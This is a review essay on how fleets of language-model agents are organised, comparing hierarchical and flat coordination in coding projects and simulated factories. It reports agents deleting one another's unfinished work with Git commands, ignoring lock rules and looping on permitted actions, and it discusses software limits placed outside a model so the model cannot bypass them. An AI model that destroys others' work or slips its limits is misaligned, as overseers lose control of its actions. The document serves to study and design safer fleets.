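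Agents were also reluctant to change the core code that everything else depended on, even when it needed changing. Lin suggests that they had learned this caution from projects with human owners. This resembles the inertia that Valckenaers and colleagues described. Cursor now permits an agent to make a focused change outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and other agents follow the errors to the comment and adapt their work, which is a form of stigmergy. This works only if the compiler detects the difference. If an agent changed a price variable from dollars to cents but kept its name and type, the old code would still compile and give the wrong total.

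### Reviewers and the Field Guide

One of two more general safeguards Cursor added is to use several kinds of reviewer, because none catches every error. Some read a worker's full record, others read only the finished code, and some run on different models. If three reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their mistakes are independent, only 2.7% of errors get past all three, but if they all miss the same errors, 30% still get through. It therefore makes sense to vary what reviewers read as well as how many there are. Lin suspects these reviews greatly improved the quality of the runs, but didn't test a fleet without them.

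The Field Guide is a folder of advice that agents write for one another, and every new agent receives its index. Lin wants agents to record surprises, because a model doesn't remember what earlier agents learned. The only limit is on length, so agents have to remove less useful advice to make room. Leuven's reservations expire over time, but a warning about a rare bug may still be valuable after a week, so a length limit suits the guide better than expiry. Lin calls the guide's results promising but doesn't measure them separately.

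### Coordination rules or hierarchy?

Both fleets in the SQLite test had planners and workers, so the improvement came from changes within a hierarchy, not from adding one. This fits Brennan and O's factory simulations, where changing how individual units made decisions mattered more than changing the structure. But Cursor didn't test a flat fleet with design documents, neutral conflict resolution and the other new rules, so the experiment can't show how much the hierarchy contributed.

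It also can't show which rule helped most, because Cursor introduced them together. Lin reports no repeated runs. The choice of models mattered too, since the best old fleet scored 77% after four hours and the worst new one scored 73%. The rules may not suit every model either. Lin wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but unlike the other models, it went into runaway spirals, and there was no time to adjust its instructions. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 without a cheaper worker model, but graded those runs only informally.

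As dsebastien points out in *Cursor Agent Swarms*, Cursor was testing its own product, and the cheap worker model, Composer, is also Cursor's. SQLite also has an unusually thorough test suite. Cursor has since built a business on this kind of organisation. Khandelwal's *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer* describes a service launched in September 2026 in which an engineer directs a fleet through a single coordinator. The industry hasn't settled on one form, though. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* offers named agents that coordinate through a shared message board, and a verifier that checks their work.

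### Flat fleets elsewhere

Flat fleets have also done better than Cursor's first attempt. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler for the programming language C without a planner. Each agent chose what it considered the most obvious next problem and claimed it by adding a file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second choose another.

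Each lock covered one task, so agents didn't have to queue for a single file as they did at Cursor. While hundreds of separate compiler tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one, which removed much of the need for a planner.

This broke down when the agents tried to compile Linux, because the whole operating system was effectively a single test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini responded with a new test rather than a supervisor. It compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler, so different agents hit different bugs. Factory researchers had also used randomness against herding, but to make agents choose differently rather than to give them different problems.

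The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of Linux, though it relied on GCC for one early stage of starting a PC. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's, and towards the end of the project new features often broke old ones. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who has built several major compilers, was generally impressed. A flat fleet can therefore produce serious work, at least with 16 agents and a good supply of separate tests.

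A smaller project had more trouble with locks. In February 2026 kiankyars set six agents, two each of Claude, Codex and Gemini, to build a simple database modelled on SQLite. Of their 154 commits, 84 (54.5%) only claimed tasks, released them or cleared old locks. That share overstates how much time coordination took, since claiming a task can take seconds and writing a new feature can take hours. The agents also duplicated code, and the agent that was supposed to remove the duplicates ran only once, at the end, and stopped halfway. Their shared progress file grew to 490 lines, the kind of growth the Field Guide's limit is meant to prevent.

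The database passed 64 test queries but failed most of a set of more than 1,000, mainly because it lacked features. In kiankyars's view, frequent testing and clear boundaries between the parts of the program helped most.

### Dividing the work beforehand

Some projects are easy to divide. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, Anthropic's program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. Bun had 1,448 files to translate, so the natural task was one file. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a translation guide, then tested the procedure on three files.

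The full run went wrong within about two minutes. Many agents were sharing one copy of the repository, and some used Git commands that set aside or deleted everyone's unfinished work. In a factory, an agent controlling one machine usually can't remove work from another, but nothing had prevented these agents from removing each other's work. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands and divided the fleet among four copies, with 16 agents on each. The agents made 6,502 commits in 11 days. Two reviewers checked each translated file, and when errors recurred, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

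Other teams have also found that they need to set boundaries in advance. Brekelmans (2026), in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*, reports that nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 sets of changes in one day, about 135 per engineer, and that agents wrote most of them. The engineers set the boundaries and reviewed mainly the riskier changes, while automatic checks and reviewer agents examined every change. Wroblewski (2026), in *Crazy Agent Scale*, describes Intent, a fleet management system that marks which tasks have to wait for others and which would conflict.

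*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) suggests that warning agents about overlapping work can come too late to prevent conflicts. Across nine scripted cases, warnings reduced merge conflicts only from 13 to 12, because they usually arrived after the edit. Giving agents separate files and a merging order beforehand reduced conflicts to zero. Muku accepts that agents editing different files will collide less, so the more important question is whether real agents keep to their assignments.

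Muku therefore tested live agents too. One agent changed an invoice amount from dollars to cents while another wrote code that used the old amount. Git could merge their work without a conflict, but the total was wrong. With Claude Opus 4.8, every run failed when the agents had no coordination or got a warning, and all 15 runs succeeded when they had a plan. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded in three of five runs. But the plan gave the second agent the exact change, while the warning was deliberately vague, so better information may explain as much of the result as better timing.

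Assigning agents separate files doesn't always prevent conflicts either. Subramanian (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, examined 715 pairs of changes, of which 167 conflicted. In 79 of those (47.3%), the two agents had edited entirely different files. The likely cause was that the agents had started from different versions of the code, so merging their work also brought in older changes that clashed. Subramanian could reapply the agents' own edits in 48 of the 79 cases, and all 48 conflicts disappeared. A planner that assigns separate files therefore also has to make sure that agents start from the same recent version.

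## Controlled experiments on how language-model agents are organised

Cursor's tests did not show how much the hierarchy contributed, but other researchers have run smaller experiments that keep the models and tasks fixed and mainly change how the agents are organised. One experiment put language-model agents in charge of a simulated factory, under the same four forms of control that engineers had compared using machine agents. No form did best at everything, and in several experiments the way the work was divided mattered more than who was in charge.

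### Language models in a simulated factory

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Hierarchy Help?*, built DESBench, a simulated plant in which agents have to finish ten jobs. One agent represents the plant, five represent its areas, and twelve represent the cells where the machines are. The areas have four, three, two, two and one cells. Machines break down, parts take time to travel between cells, a full buffer blocks the parts behind it, and resources such as energy are limited.

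The four forms differ in how a job reaches a cell:

- Under central control, the plant agent picks a cell, which has to accept the job.
- Under hierarchical control, the plant agent picks an area, the area agent picks a cell, and the cell has to accept. If the assignment fails, the problem goes back up to the plant.
- Under heterarchical control, cells bid for the job in a version of the contract net, and can refuse it.
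- Under holonic control, jobs come down from the plant as in the hierarchy, but a cell can refuse. The area then tries its other cells before it turns to the plant.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen-3.5, each in two agent frameworks (the software that connects the agents). Every combination of rules, model and framework had 30 runs, ten in each of three scenarios. The averages were:

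| Form of control | Model | Jobs finished (of 10) | Time when the run ended | Violations of limits | Messages | Runs cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | All three | 9.8 | 76 | 32 | 118 | 3% |
| Hierarchical | All three | 8.9 | 62 | 52 | 112 | 19% |
| Heterarchical | All three | 9.5 | 64 | 55 | 319 | 9% |
| Holonic | GPT-5.4 | 3.1 | 27 | 5 | 94 | 97% |
| Holonic | Qwen-3.5 | 3.5 | 29 | 15 | 67 | 80% |
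| Holonic | Gemini 3 Flash | 9.0 | 58 | 51 | 119 | 27% |

Central control finished nearly all its jobs with few messages, but it was slow and missed due dates by more. It violated limits less often than the hierarchy and was over its energy budget for about 8 time units, compared with 31 for the hierarchy. But the total excess energy was about the same, so its breaches were shorter and more severe.

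With bidding, the agents finished almost as many jobs in less time but sent more messages. GPT-5.4 used up to 471 per run, about four times as many as under central control, and the other two models used about 245. The bidding took place inside the plant's fixed structure of areas and cells, and a mediator settled each award, so this condition isn't a pure heterarchy. Wang and colleagues call it "mediated". The test therefore shows the effect of adding bidding to a layered system, not the effect of removing the supervisors.

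### Why unfinished work looks fast

DESBench records the makespan as the simulated time when a run ends, even if some jobs are unfinished. If the plant gets stuck at time 26 with seven jobs left, the makespan is 26. So although the holonic runs with GPT-5.4 seem more than twice as fast as any other form of control, their makespans don't show that they finished the jobs sooner.

Dividing finished jobs by time removes the apparent advantage. GPT-5.4 finished about 11 jobs per 100 time units under holonic rules, 12 under central control and 16 with bidding. This measure slightly understates the performance of runs that stop early, because the first jobs need time to pass through an empty plant.

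The low number of violations probably has the same cause, since a plant that has stopped working can't use much energy. Wang and colleagues say holonic control was best at staying within limits, and attribute this to cautious local decisions. But with Gemini 3 Flash, the holonic plant finished nine jobs and committed 51 violations, about as many as the hierarchy.

The right to refuse work doesn't fully explain why the other two models got stuck, because cells could also refuse under bidding, where GPT-5.4 finished 9.8 jobs. How each system handles refusals may matter more. Bidding finds a willing cell before awarding the job. A holonic area assigns the job first and looks for another cell if the first refuses, but the smallest area has only one cell.

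Holonic control had been the best or joint best form in the ADACOR2 benchmark, where designers had written the rules for when a machine should use its freedom. DESBench leaves that judgement to a language model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of control generally matters more than the model. That is true of the first three forms. Under holonic control, however, units are free to refuse, so the whole plant depends on how well they use that freedom, and changing the model raised the number of finished jobs from three to nine. No switch between the other forms had nearly as large an effect.

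The agents also had to answer with the number of a permitted action, without first reasoning in writing. This keeps the comparison controlled, but fleets normally use models that reason at length. The main comparison doesn't include a conventional scheduling program, so it doesn't show whether any of the language-model plants was well run.

### Teams against a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents on a wider range of work. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and organisation, using nine models and six task sets. The teams took four forms:

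- Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without comparing them.
- In a central team, an orchestrator divided the work, checked the results and combined them.
- In a decentralised team, every agent could exchange messages with every other, and they debated until they agreed.
- A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct messages between workers.

The table shows how two of these forms changed the success rate relative to a single agent:

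| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Central team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

These are relative changes, so the central team's 80.8% gain in financial analysis is a rise in success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Debate did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all task sets and forms, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

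Financial analysis divides easily. One agent can study regulation and news, another a company's official filings, and a third the effect on its operations. An orchestrator can then combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, are short chains of dependent steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting job was necessary.

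Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same number of tokens, about 4,800 per trial on average, which each team's agents had to share. A single agent took 7.2 turns and a central team 27.7, which leaves about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team. Equal budgets are a fair way to isolate the effect of organisation, but companies usually start a fleet because they are willing to spend more. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents with shared rewards, notes that Anthropic attributed most of the gain from its own multi-agent research system to the extra tokens. A team that does worse than a single agent on a fixed budget could still be worth having with a larger one.

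The most robust result is that teams helped little or hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Below that level, teams could improve performance but did not always do so, as the web research and command-line results show.

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict success rates from the AI model's ability, the task and how the agents coordinated. On new data, it explained about 37% of the variation (R² = 0.373). A simpler version using only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so detailed measures of coordination added very little. One likely reason is that the same form of organisation helps with some tasks and harms others, so its average effect is small. The full model was better at ranking forms of organisation than at predicting scores. Within familiar task sets, it picked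 the best form for 87% of the combinations held back for testing.

### What error amplification measures

The best-known figures from Kim and colleagues are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and central teams only 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent already failed more than half of the tasks.

The study defines two measures. Task-level amplification compares failure rates directly:

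task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

Averaged over all six task sets, the single agent failed 53.4% of the time, independent agents 63.0% and central teams 53.7%. Dividing the multi-agent failure rates by the single agent's gives an amplification of about 1.18 for independent agents and about 1.01 for central teams. Kim and colleagues give a typical range of 1.1 to 1.3.

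The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are values of trace-level amplification, an estimate of the extra computing work caused by coordination failures between agents. It is based on the tokens in records of their runs. A single agent scores 1, hybrid teams 5.1 and debating teams 7.8.

This definition is hard to reconcile with the result for independent agents, which never communicate. Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures among these agents when they sorted errors by type, yet the agents score highest on a measure of the work such failures cause. Elsewhere the researchers describe the measure as showing errors that pass unchecked into the final answer. That description suits independent agents better, but it refers to a different quantity. Amplification had no significant effect of its own on success once the statistical model controlled for other factors.

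The error counts are better evidence that central checking helps. Independent agents left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases and central teams in 8.3%. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. But more links between agents created more ways to fail. Coordination failures affected 1.8% of cases in central teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had both an orchestrator and direct messages between agents.

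### Giving one agent authority over others

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tried to isolate one of the many differences between centralised and flat teams, the manager's authority to send work back. Five agents, acting as researcher, analyst, writer, critic and manager, wrote two business reports about each of 43 laptops, with the same models in the same roles both times. The manager could send work back for revision up to twice in one version and could only comment in the other.

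The manager's authority made the reports slightly worse. On a five-point scale, usefulness averaged 4.62 with authority and 4.72 without it, and clarity was also lower with authority. The team whose manager had authority used 51.5% more tokens. Its reports were not longer, but they contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". Before any revision, the two teams' drafts were statistically indistinguishable, which suggests that revision made the reports worse. Language models tend to give in to criticism, and a writer told to fix something may make its claims vaguer.

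These differences are small, and the judges were the same five models that had written the reports. The manager with authority also read all the work so far, while the other read only the latest piece, so authority wasn't the only difference between the two managers.

Agachan and colleagues argue that authority improves work when the manager can verify it, and harms it when the manager can only offer an opinion. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test whether authority helps when the manager can verify the work, because the technical specifications were the only part of the reports with checkable answers, and both teams got nearly all of those right.

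Authority also has to affect the work to make a difference. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) kept the working procedure fixed and changed which agent was accountable for the result. It reports that the change mattered only when the finished work passed through the accountable agent, and only because a different model then did the work. The samples were small, but the researchers repeated the tests three times.

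Job titles had even less effect in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026), which tested agents on writing data-analysis programs. Calling an agent a "data scientist" or an "engineer" barely changed its results. Giving it an expert's written procedure raised accuracy scores on two data sets from about 42 and 65 to 94 or more. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, so a newer one might need the procedure less. But the job-title result fits Anthropic's experience that naming one agent chief executive of a game-building team made little difference.

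### Settings between central and flat

Researchers in Bremen had asked whether factories work best with an intermediate degree of autonomy. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with five language-model agents, all running on the same model. They used a scale, d, from 0 to 1. At 0, a central controller receives the whole question, plans the work, chooses workers and reviews their results. At 1, the question goes to a flat network where each agent can answer it, split it or pass it on.

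In between, a coordinator first divides the question into pieces. It sends each piece to the flat network with probability p, and otherwise to the central controller:

- p = 2d for small pieces, when d is above 0 and at most 0.5
- p = 2d − 1 for larger pieces, when d is above 0.5 and below 1

At both 0.2 and 0.7, for example, a piece has a 40% chance of going to the flat network, but the pieces are larger at 0.7. Peng and colleagues tried 15 settings on five sets of questions, and repeated one set with agents that had practised on similar questions. The table shows the average accuracy at four settings and at the best one:

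| Questions | Central, undivided (d = 0) | Central, small pieces (d = 0.0001) | Flat, small pieces (d = 0.5) | Flat, undivided (d = 1) | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7% | 75.0% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% (d = 1) |
| AIME | 61.9% | 60.0% | 58.1% | 48.1% | 66.7% (d = 0.6) |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.2% | 82.4% | 85.6% | 84.1% | 85.6% (d = 0.5) |
| MMLU-Pro with practice | 70.5% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 64.3% | 84.8% (d = 0.25 and 0.5001) |
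| RBench-T | 55.8% | 63.3% | 69.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% (d = 0.5001) |
| SMFR | 24.3% | 41.1% | 34.4% | 4.2% | 41.1% (d = 0.0001) |

An intermediate setting beat both ends of the scale in five of the six cases. This does not clearly support shared authority, because at a setting of 0.0001 the central controller still receives practically every piece. Dividing the question generally mattered more than who handled the pieces. Moving from 0 to 0.0001, where the main change is that the coordinator divides the question, raised accuracy by between 7 and 53 percentage points in five cases. When both arrangements used small pieces, replacing the central controller with the flat network changed accuracy by between −7 and +13 points.

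Several of the best settings hardly mix the two systems. Results on SMFR and RBench-T were best when nearly every piece went to the central controller, and results on MMLU-Pro were best when every piece went to the flat network. Peng and colleagues accept that mixing may not have caused the gains. As with the Bremen scale, a single number for autonomy combines decisions that an engineer would want to make separately.

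Smaller pieces also made the results more consistent. The variance between repeated runs was 1.1 to 4 times as high with larger pieces, probably because an agent with a broad task has more choices to make. The undivided flat network's scores varied especially widely on MMLU-Pro after practice, from 46% in one run to 82% in the other.

### Who can talk to whom

The experiments described so far used at most 18 agents. Orogat and colleagues tested networks of 4 to 100 agents, each of which could message only its neighbours. They kept the model fixed and changed the pattern of links.

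Some tasks needed only local information. In one, each agent had to choose a colour different from its neighbours' colours, much as two machines that share a tool have to choose different times to use it. With 100 agents, sparse networks still got 81% to 98% of the way to a correct solution. Other tasks needed information from everyone. When all the agents had to agree on one value, only a network that linked every pair succeeded consistently. It took three rounds at any size, but token use rose from 61,000 with 8 agents to 2.6 million with 100. Passing messages down a chain was too slow for large groups, taking more than 40 rounds with 50 agents.

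Each configuration ran only once, so small differences between configurations are weak evidence. Orogat and colleagues deliberately gave the agents no shared record, because it would have made agents equally well informed in every network. A fleet with a common database, like Anthropic's 1,000 agents, could spread information without linking every pair of agents.

The same study shows how easily software can distort a comparison of structures. Orogat and colleagues asked "What is 2+2?" through different agent frameworks. A direct call to the model took about half a second, while Concordia, a framework in which a shared environment controls the agents' turns, took 30.6 seconds. The researchers then wrote a minimal program with the same structure, and it took 0.52 seconds, so almost all the delay came from Concordia's implementation rather than its structure.

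### Where the results conflict

Some disagreements come from names. "Central" and "flat" mean different things in each experiment:

| Study | More central version | Flatter version |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A plant agent assigns each job to a cell | Cells bid through a mediator |
| Kim and colleagues | An orchestrator assigns and checks work | All agents debate with one another |
| Agachan and colleagues | A manager can demand revisions | A manager can only comment |
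| Peng and colleagues | A controller plans, assigns and reviews | Agents answer, split or pass on work |
| Orogat and colleagues | Every agent can message every other | Agents can message only their neighbours |

Orogat and colleagues use a fully linked network to imitate a central hub, while Kim and colleagues use the same pattern of links for their decentralised team. A result about "central" agents in the first study can therefore be evidence for "decentralised" organisation as the second study defines it.

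The findings on review differ in substance, not just in terminology. Kim and colleagues found fewer errors when an orchestrator checked the work, whereas Agachan and colleagues found that a manager's revisions made reports worse. The tasks may explain this, since a wrong financial figure is easier to identify than a weak business recommendation. But checkability can't be the whole explanation, because Agachan and colleagues cite two earlier studies that both used questions with short, checkable answers and still disagreed, one favouring flat teams and the other layered ones.

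Sources also disagree about where to use the strongest model. Lin argued that Cursor's fleets needed it mainly for planning. But when Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams for web research, teams with strong workers did better than teams with a strong orchestrator. Among Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% when every agent was strong. The right choice may depend on which part of the task is hardest. In web research, the workers have to find the answer, while in Cursor's database project, dividing the work poorly could ruin everything that depended on that division.

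### From small teams to fleets of thousands

Most of these experiments used a handful of agents. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues used up to nine, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Fleets are far larger. According to *Avalon-M1*, the AI model Kimi could divide a task among up to 100 agents in one version and 300 in the next. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes fleet had about 10,000.

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the total number of turns that a team of n agents takes:

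turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For a task that one agent completes in seven turns, the formula gives about 157 turns for ten agents and, if extended, about 21 million for 10,000. The larger figure is unrealistic because the formula comes from teams of up to four agents, some of which sent messages to every colleague, while large fleets limit contact. OpenAI divided its agents into groups, and Cursor's workers don't communicate with each other.

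Full contact would also overwhelm each agent. In a fully linked network of 10,000 agents, each would receive 9,999 messages every round. At 50 tokens per message, an agent would have to read about half a million tokens before doing any work. The finding that general agreement needs full contact therefore suggests that a large fleet should avoid decisions that every agent must agree on, or record them where all agents can read them.

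The small experiments are most useful as evidence about one branch of a fleet. A planner with a dozen workers faces the same questions as a central team in the experiments, such as whether a task divides naturally and whether the planner can verify the results. But the experiments can't show problems between branches, such as the split-brain design in Cursor's old fleet.

The experiments are also too short to reveal problems that build up slowly. Kim and colleagues' trials used about 4,800 tokens each, while OpenAI's agents produced about 13 million tokens apiece. Cursor's most contested file became a bottleneck only after hundreds of agents had added to it, which couldn't happen in a trial of a few dozen turns.

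Rare failures are also easy to miss. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong, such as deleting other agents' work, once in every 1,000 assignments. An experiment with five agents and 43 reports has 215 assignments, so there is an 81% chance that the failure never occurs in it. In a fleet of 1,000 agents that each complete ten assignments, it would occur about ten times on average.

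## How language-model agents differ from machine agents

An agent that controls a lathe and a language-model worker can hold the same place in a hierarchy but fail in different ways. A fleet designer therefore has to ask which property of machine agents made a factory-control rule work, and whether language models share it, before borrowing the rule. Some differences weaken the factory lessons; for example, a spare copy of a model is a poorer backup than a spare mill. Other differences help, because software is far easier to stop and replace than machinery, and its actions are far easier to undo.

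### Thin and thick autonomy

Zhang says that a machine agent has thin autonomy. Its designer fixes the messages, the bidding rules and the objective, and the agent only chooses within them. In the workshop, mill B's agent can only choose whether to bid for order 1. An agent with thick autonomy can change the protocol as it works. When mill A breaks down, such an agent might do something other than bid, such as suggest a different sequence of operations or ask whether the customer would accept half the batch today.

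Zhang argues that factory researchers largely solved their safety problems by restricting the protocol, but that this solution "does not transfer". Machine safety standards rely on control logic that engineers can analyse exhaustively, but nobody can list everything a language model might propose.

Both parts of this argument are too strong. At Rockwell's steel mill, the agents could only bid for cooling, yet approving the system for production would have taken more than 51,000 tests. Designers can also choose not to give a model thick autonomy. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes software that turns a model's output into a structured request, checks it against permissions and the state of the task, and passes it on through an interface that accepts only certain types of data. *Mozi* (2026), a system for drug discovery, gives each worker only the tools for its role, so a research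 worker can't start a compute-heavy chemistry simulation.

However, the limits need to move into software that the model can't bypass. *KAPPS* (2026) points out that in the original holonic designs, the rules that limited a holon's autonomy operated inside each agent. That was reasonable for agents running fixed code, but a language model can overlook a rule in its instructions, as Cursor's agents did with their lock.

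Software outside the agents can keep a mill from ever holding more than five parts by refusing the sixth, but it can't guarantee that the orders are finished, because that depends on the agents choosing sensibly among the permitted actions. In Wang and colleagues' simulated plant, the models could only answer with the number of a permitted action, and GPT-5.4 still left about seven of ten jobs unfinished under holonic rules.

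Restricting an agent to certain tools also does little if those tools are broad. A command line counts as one tool but allows thousands of actions, which is how the agents translating Bun could delete one another's work. Zhang's warning therefore applies to broad tools and to whether the work gets done, but much less to hard limits on what an agent may access or change.

### Language models above conventional control

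Zhang sees two ways to certify language-model agents. Regulators could accept statistical evidence of safety, as they have begun to do for self-driving cars. Or designers could build the lower levels from conventional parts that engineers can certify, and confine the language model to the level above them. Several research groups have tried the second approach.

In *LLM-Enhanced Holonic Architecture for Self-Adaptive System of Systems*, Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues (2025) propose putting a language model in every holon, from supervisors down to vehicles. A layer of conventional robot software would turn the model's decisions into commands. They illustrate the design with a passenger's trip by car, air taxi and car again, but they had not built or tested it when they published the paper.

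Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2024) changed only one step of a contract net in *A Large Language Model-based multi-agent manufacturing system for intelligent shopfloor*. Conventional agents submit the bids. One language-model agent analyses them, and a second extracts the name of the winning machine for the rest of the software to use. The language model therefore has little autonomy. On 15 test problems, each run with three ways of ordering the queues, this system had the shortest makespan in 39 of 45 comparisons. It also performed best in a laboratory factory in Wuxi.

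Zhao and colleagues compared it only with weak methods, though, which sent each part to the fastest machine, to the one with the least work waiting, or to one chosen at random. They didn't include a program that searches for good schedules. A language model can also pass the calculation to such a program, as in Korth and Benfer (2026), which planned production with data from an automotive supplier.

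Lim and Kovalenko (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Enabled Control Architecture for Dynamic Resource Capability Exploration*, let a language model change what the machine agents could offer. Their simulated chip factory has 20 stations and nine robots, each limited to its own area. When a robot breaks down, the model picks another to cover for it. A program checks that the chosen robot exists and that its new movements stay within operating and safety limits. If either check fails, the model gets feedback and tries again. The machine agents then resume bidding, with that robot now among their options.

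With four breakdowns, the factory finished 23, 23 and 21 of 25 parts in three runs, compared with 15 under the older system. But the older system couldn't extend a robot's area, so the gain may have come from that ability rather than the model's judgement. A fixed rule, such as choosing the nearest robot that passes the checks, might have done as well. Lim and Kovalenko ignored the model's response time, and they report that the model sometimes weighted the factors inconsistently for no clear reason.

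In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to choose responses to faults in two simulated chemical plants. Fixed rules and a simulation check each plan before it reaches the equipment, and a conventional safety system takes over if no plan passes in time. In a mixing plant with five kinds of fault, GPT-4.1-mini recovered from the fault in all 50 runs and the older GPT-4o-mini in 41. In a reactor, they recovered in 28 and 23 of 30 runs, respectively. Each model call took roughly two to three seconds, which is acceptable for slow chemical processes but not for control in milliseconds.

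The simulation can check responses only to faults that engineers have modelled. This limitation matters because unforeseen faults are a main reason to use a language model. If the fault is new, the plant has to run an unchecked plan or shut down.

Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, suggest a partial way out, which is to restrict the agents' actions but not their reasoning about what went wrong. Their simulated factory places wooden blocks on plates, with six modules around a conveyor. Software hides every tool that would be physically impossible to use at that moment. The agents, running on the open model Gemma 4, had no programmed responses to faults. All three arrangements handled ordinary orders well, but hidden faults separated them. Each figure is the share of ten runs that succeeded:

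| Hidden fault | Orchestrator with module agents | Module agents as equals | One agent for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assembly module has only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| An assembly module reports success but places nothing | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| A conveyor section reports success but moves nothing | 100% | 50% | 40% |

The agents often diagnosed faults that nobody had prepared them for, using only permitted actions. This supports the holonic idea of bounded autonomy. But when the orchestrator failed on the defective blocks, it kept sending plates between assembly and inspection until time ran out, after about 17 minutes and two million tokens. Every step was permitted, so language-model agents also need limits on time, cost and repetition, which a machine agent with simple rules may not need.

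### Copies that share blind spots

Factories get much of their robustness from spare machines, because when one mill breaks down, another usually still works. Reassigning a failed task to another copy of the same language model helps less, because the copy has the same weaknesses and may fail in the same way.

Using a different model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when different companies had made the models.

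Some of this overlap comes from the questions, since some wrong answers tempt people too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

A simple formula shows why this matters. If n forecasters are equally good and their errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error to this fraction of one forecaster's:

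r + (1 − r) / n

Three forecasters cut the variance by 53% at a correlation of 0.2 but by 15% at 0.77, where even 1,000 forecasters would cut it by only 23%.

Voting has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so voting often failed to select a correct answer that was available. Part of the loss may come from giving weaker models equal votes, but models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

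A second review by the same model is still useful because copies differ in what they find. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviewers using the same model both found 52.2% of the problems that either found. If each reported 100 problems, about 69 would appear on both lists, and the second reviewer would add about 31. People aren't fully independent either. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, recounted in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), programs that people had written separately failed together far more often than expected by chance.

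Shared blind spots weaken the factory argument for redundancy and make herding a greater concern. Agents with the same model and information are likely to make the same choice. Factory engineers reduced herding by adding randomness, but *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found no noticeable benefit from new random seeds or mixing models. Giving agents different problems, as Carlini did with the C compiler, may work better because it doesn't rely on them to think differently.

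### Misread instructions and false reports

Machine agents exchange messages with fixed fields, such as an operation and a deadline, so the receiver has little to interpret. Language-model agents often send each other ordinary sentences, which leaves more room for misunderstanding. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of such teams into 14 modes:

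| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification and design | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
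| Checking | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

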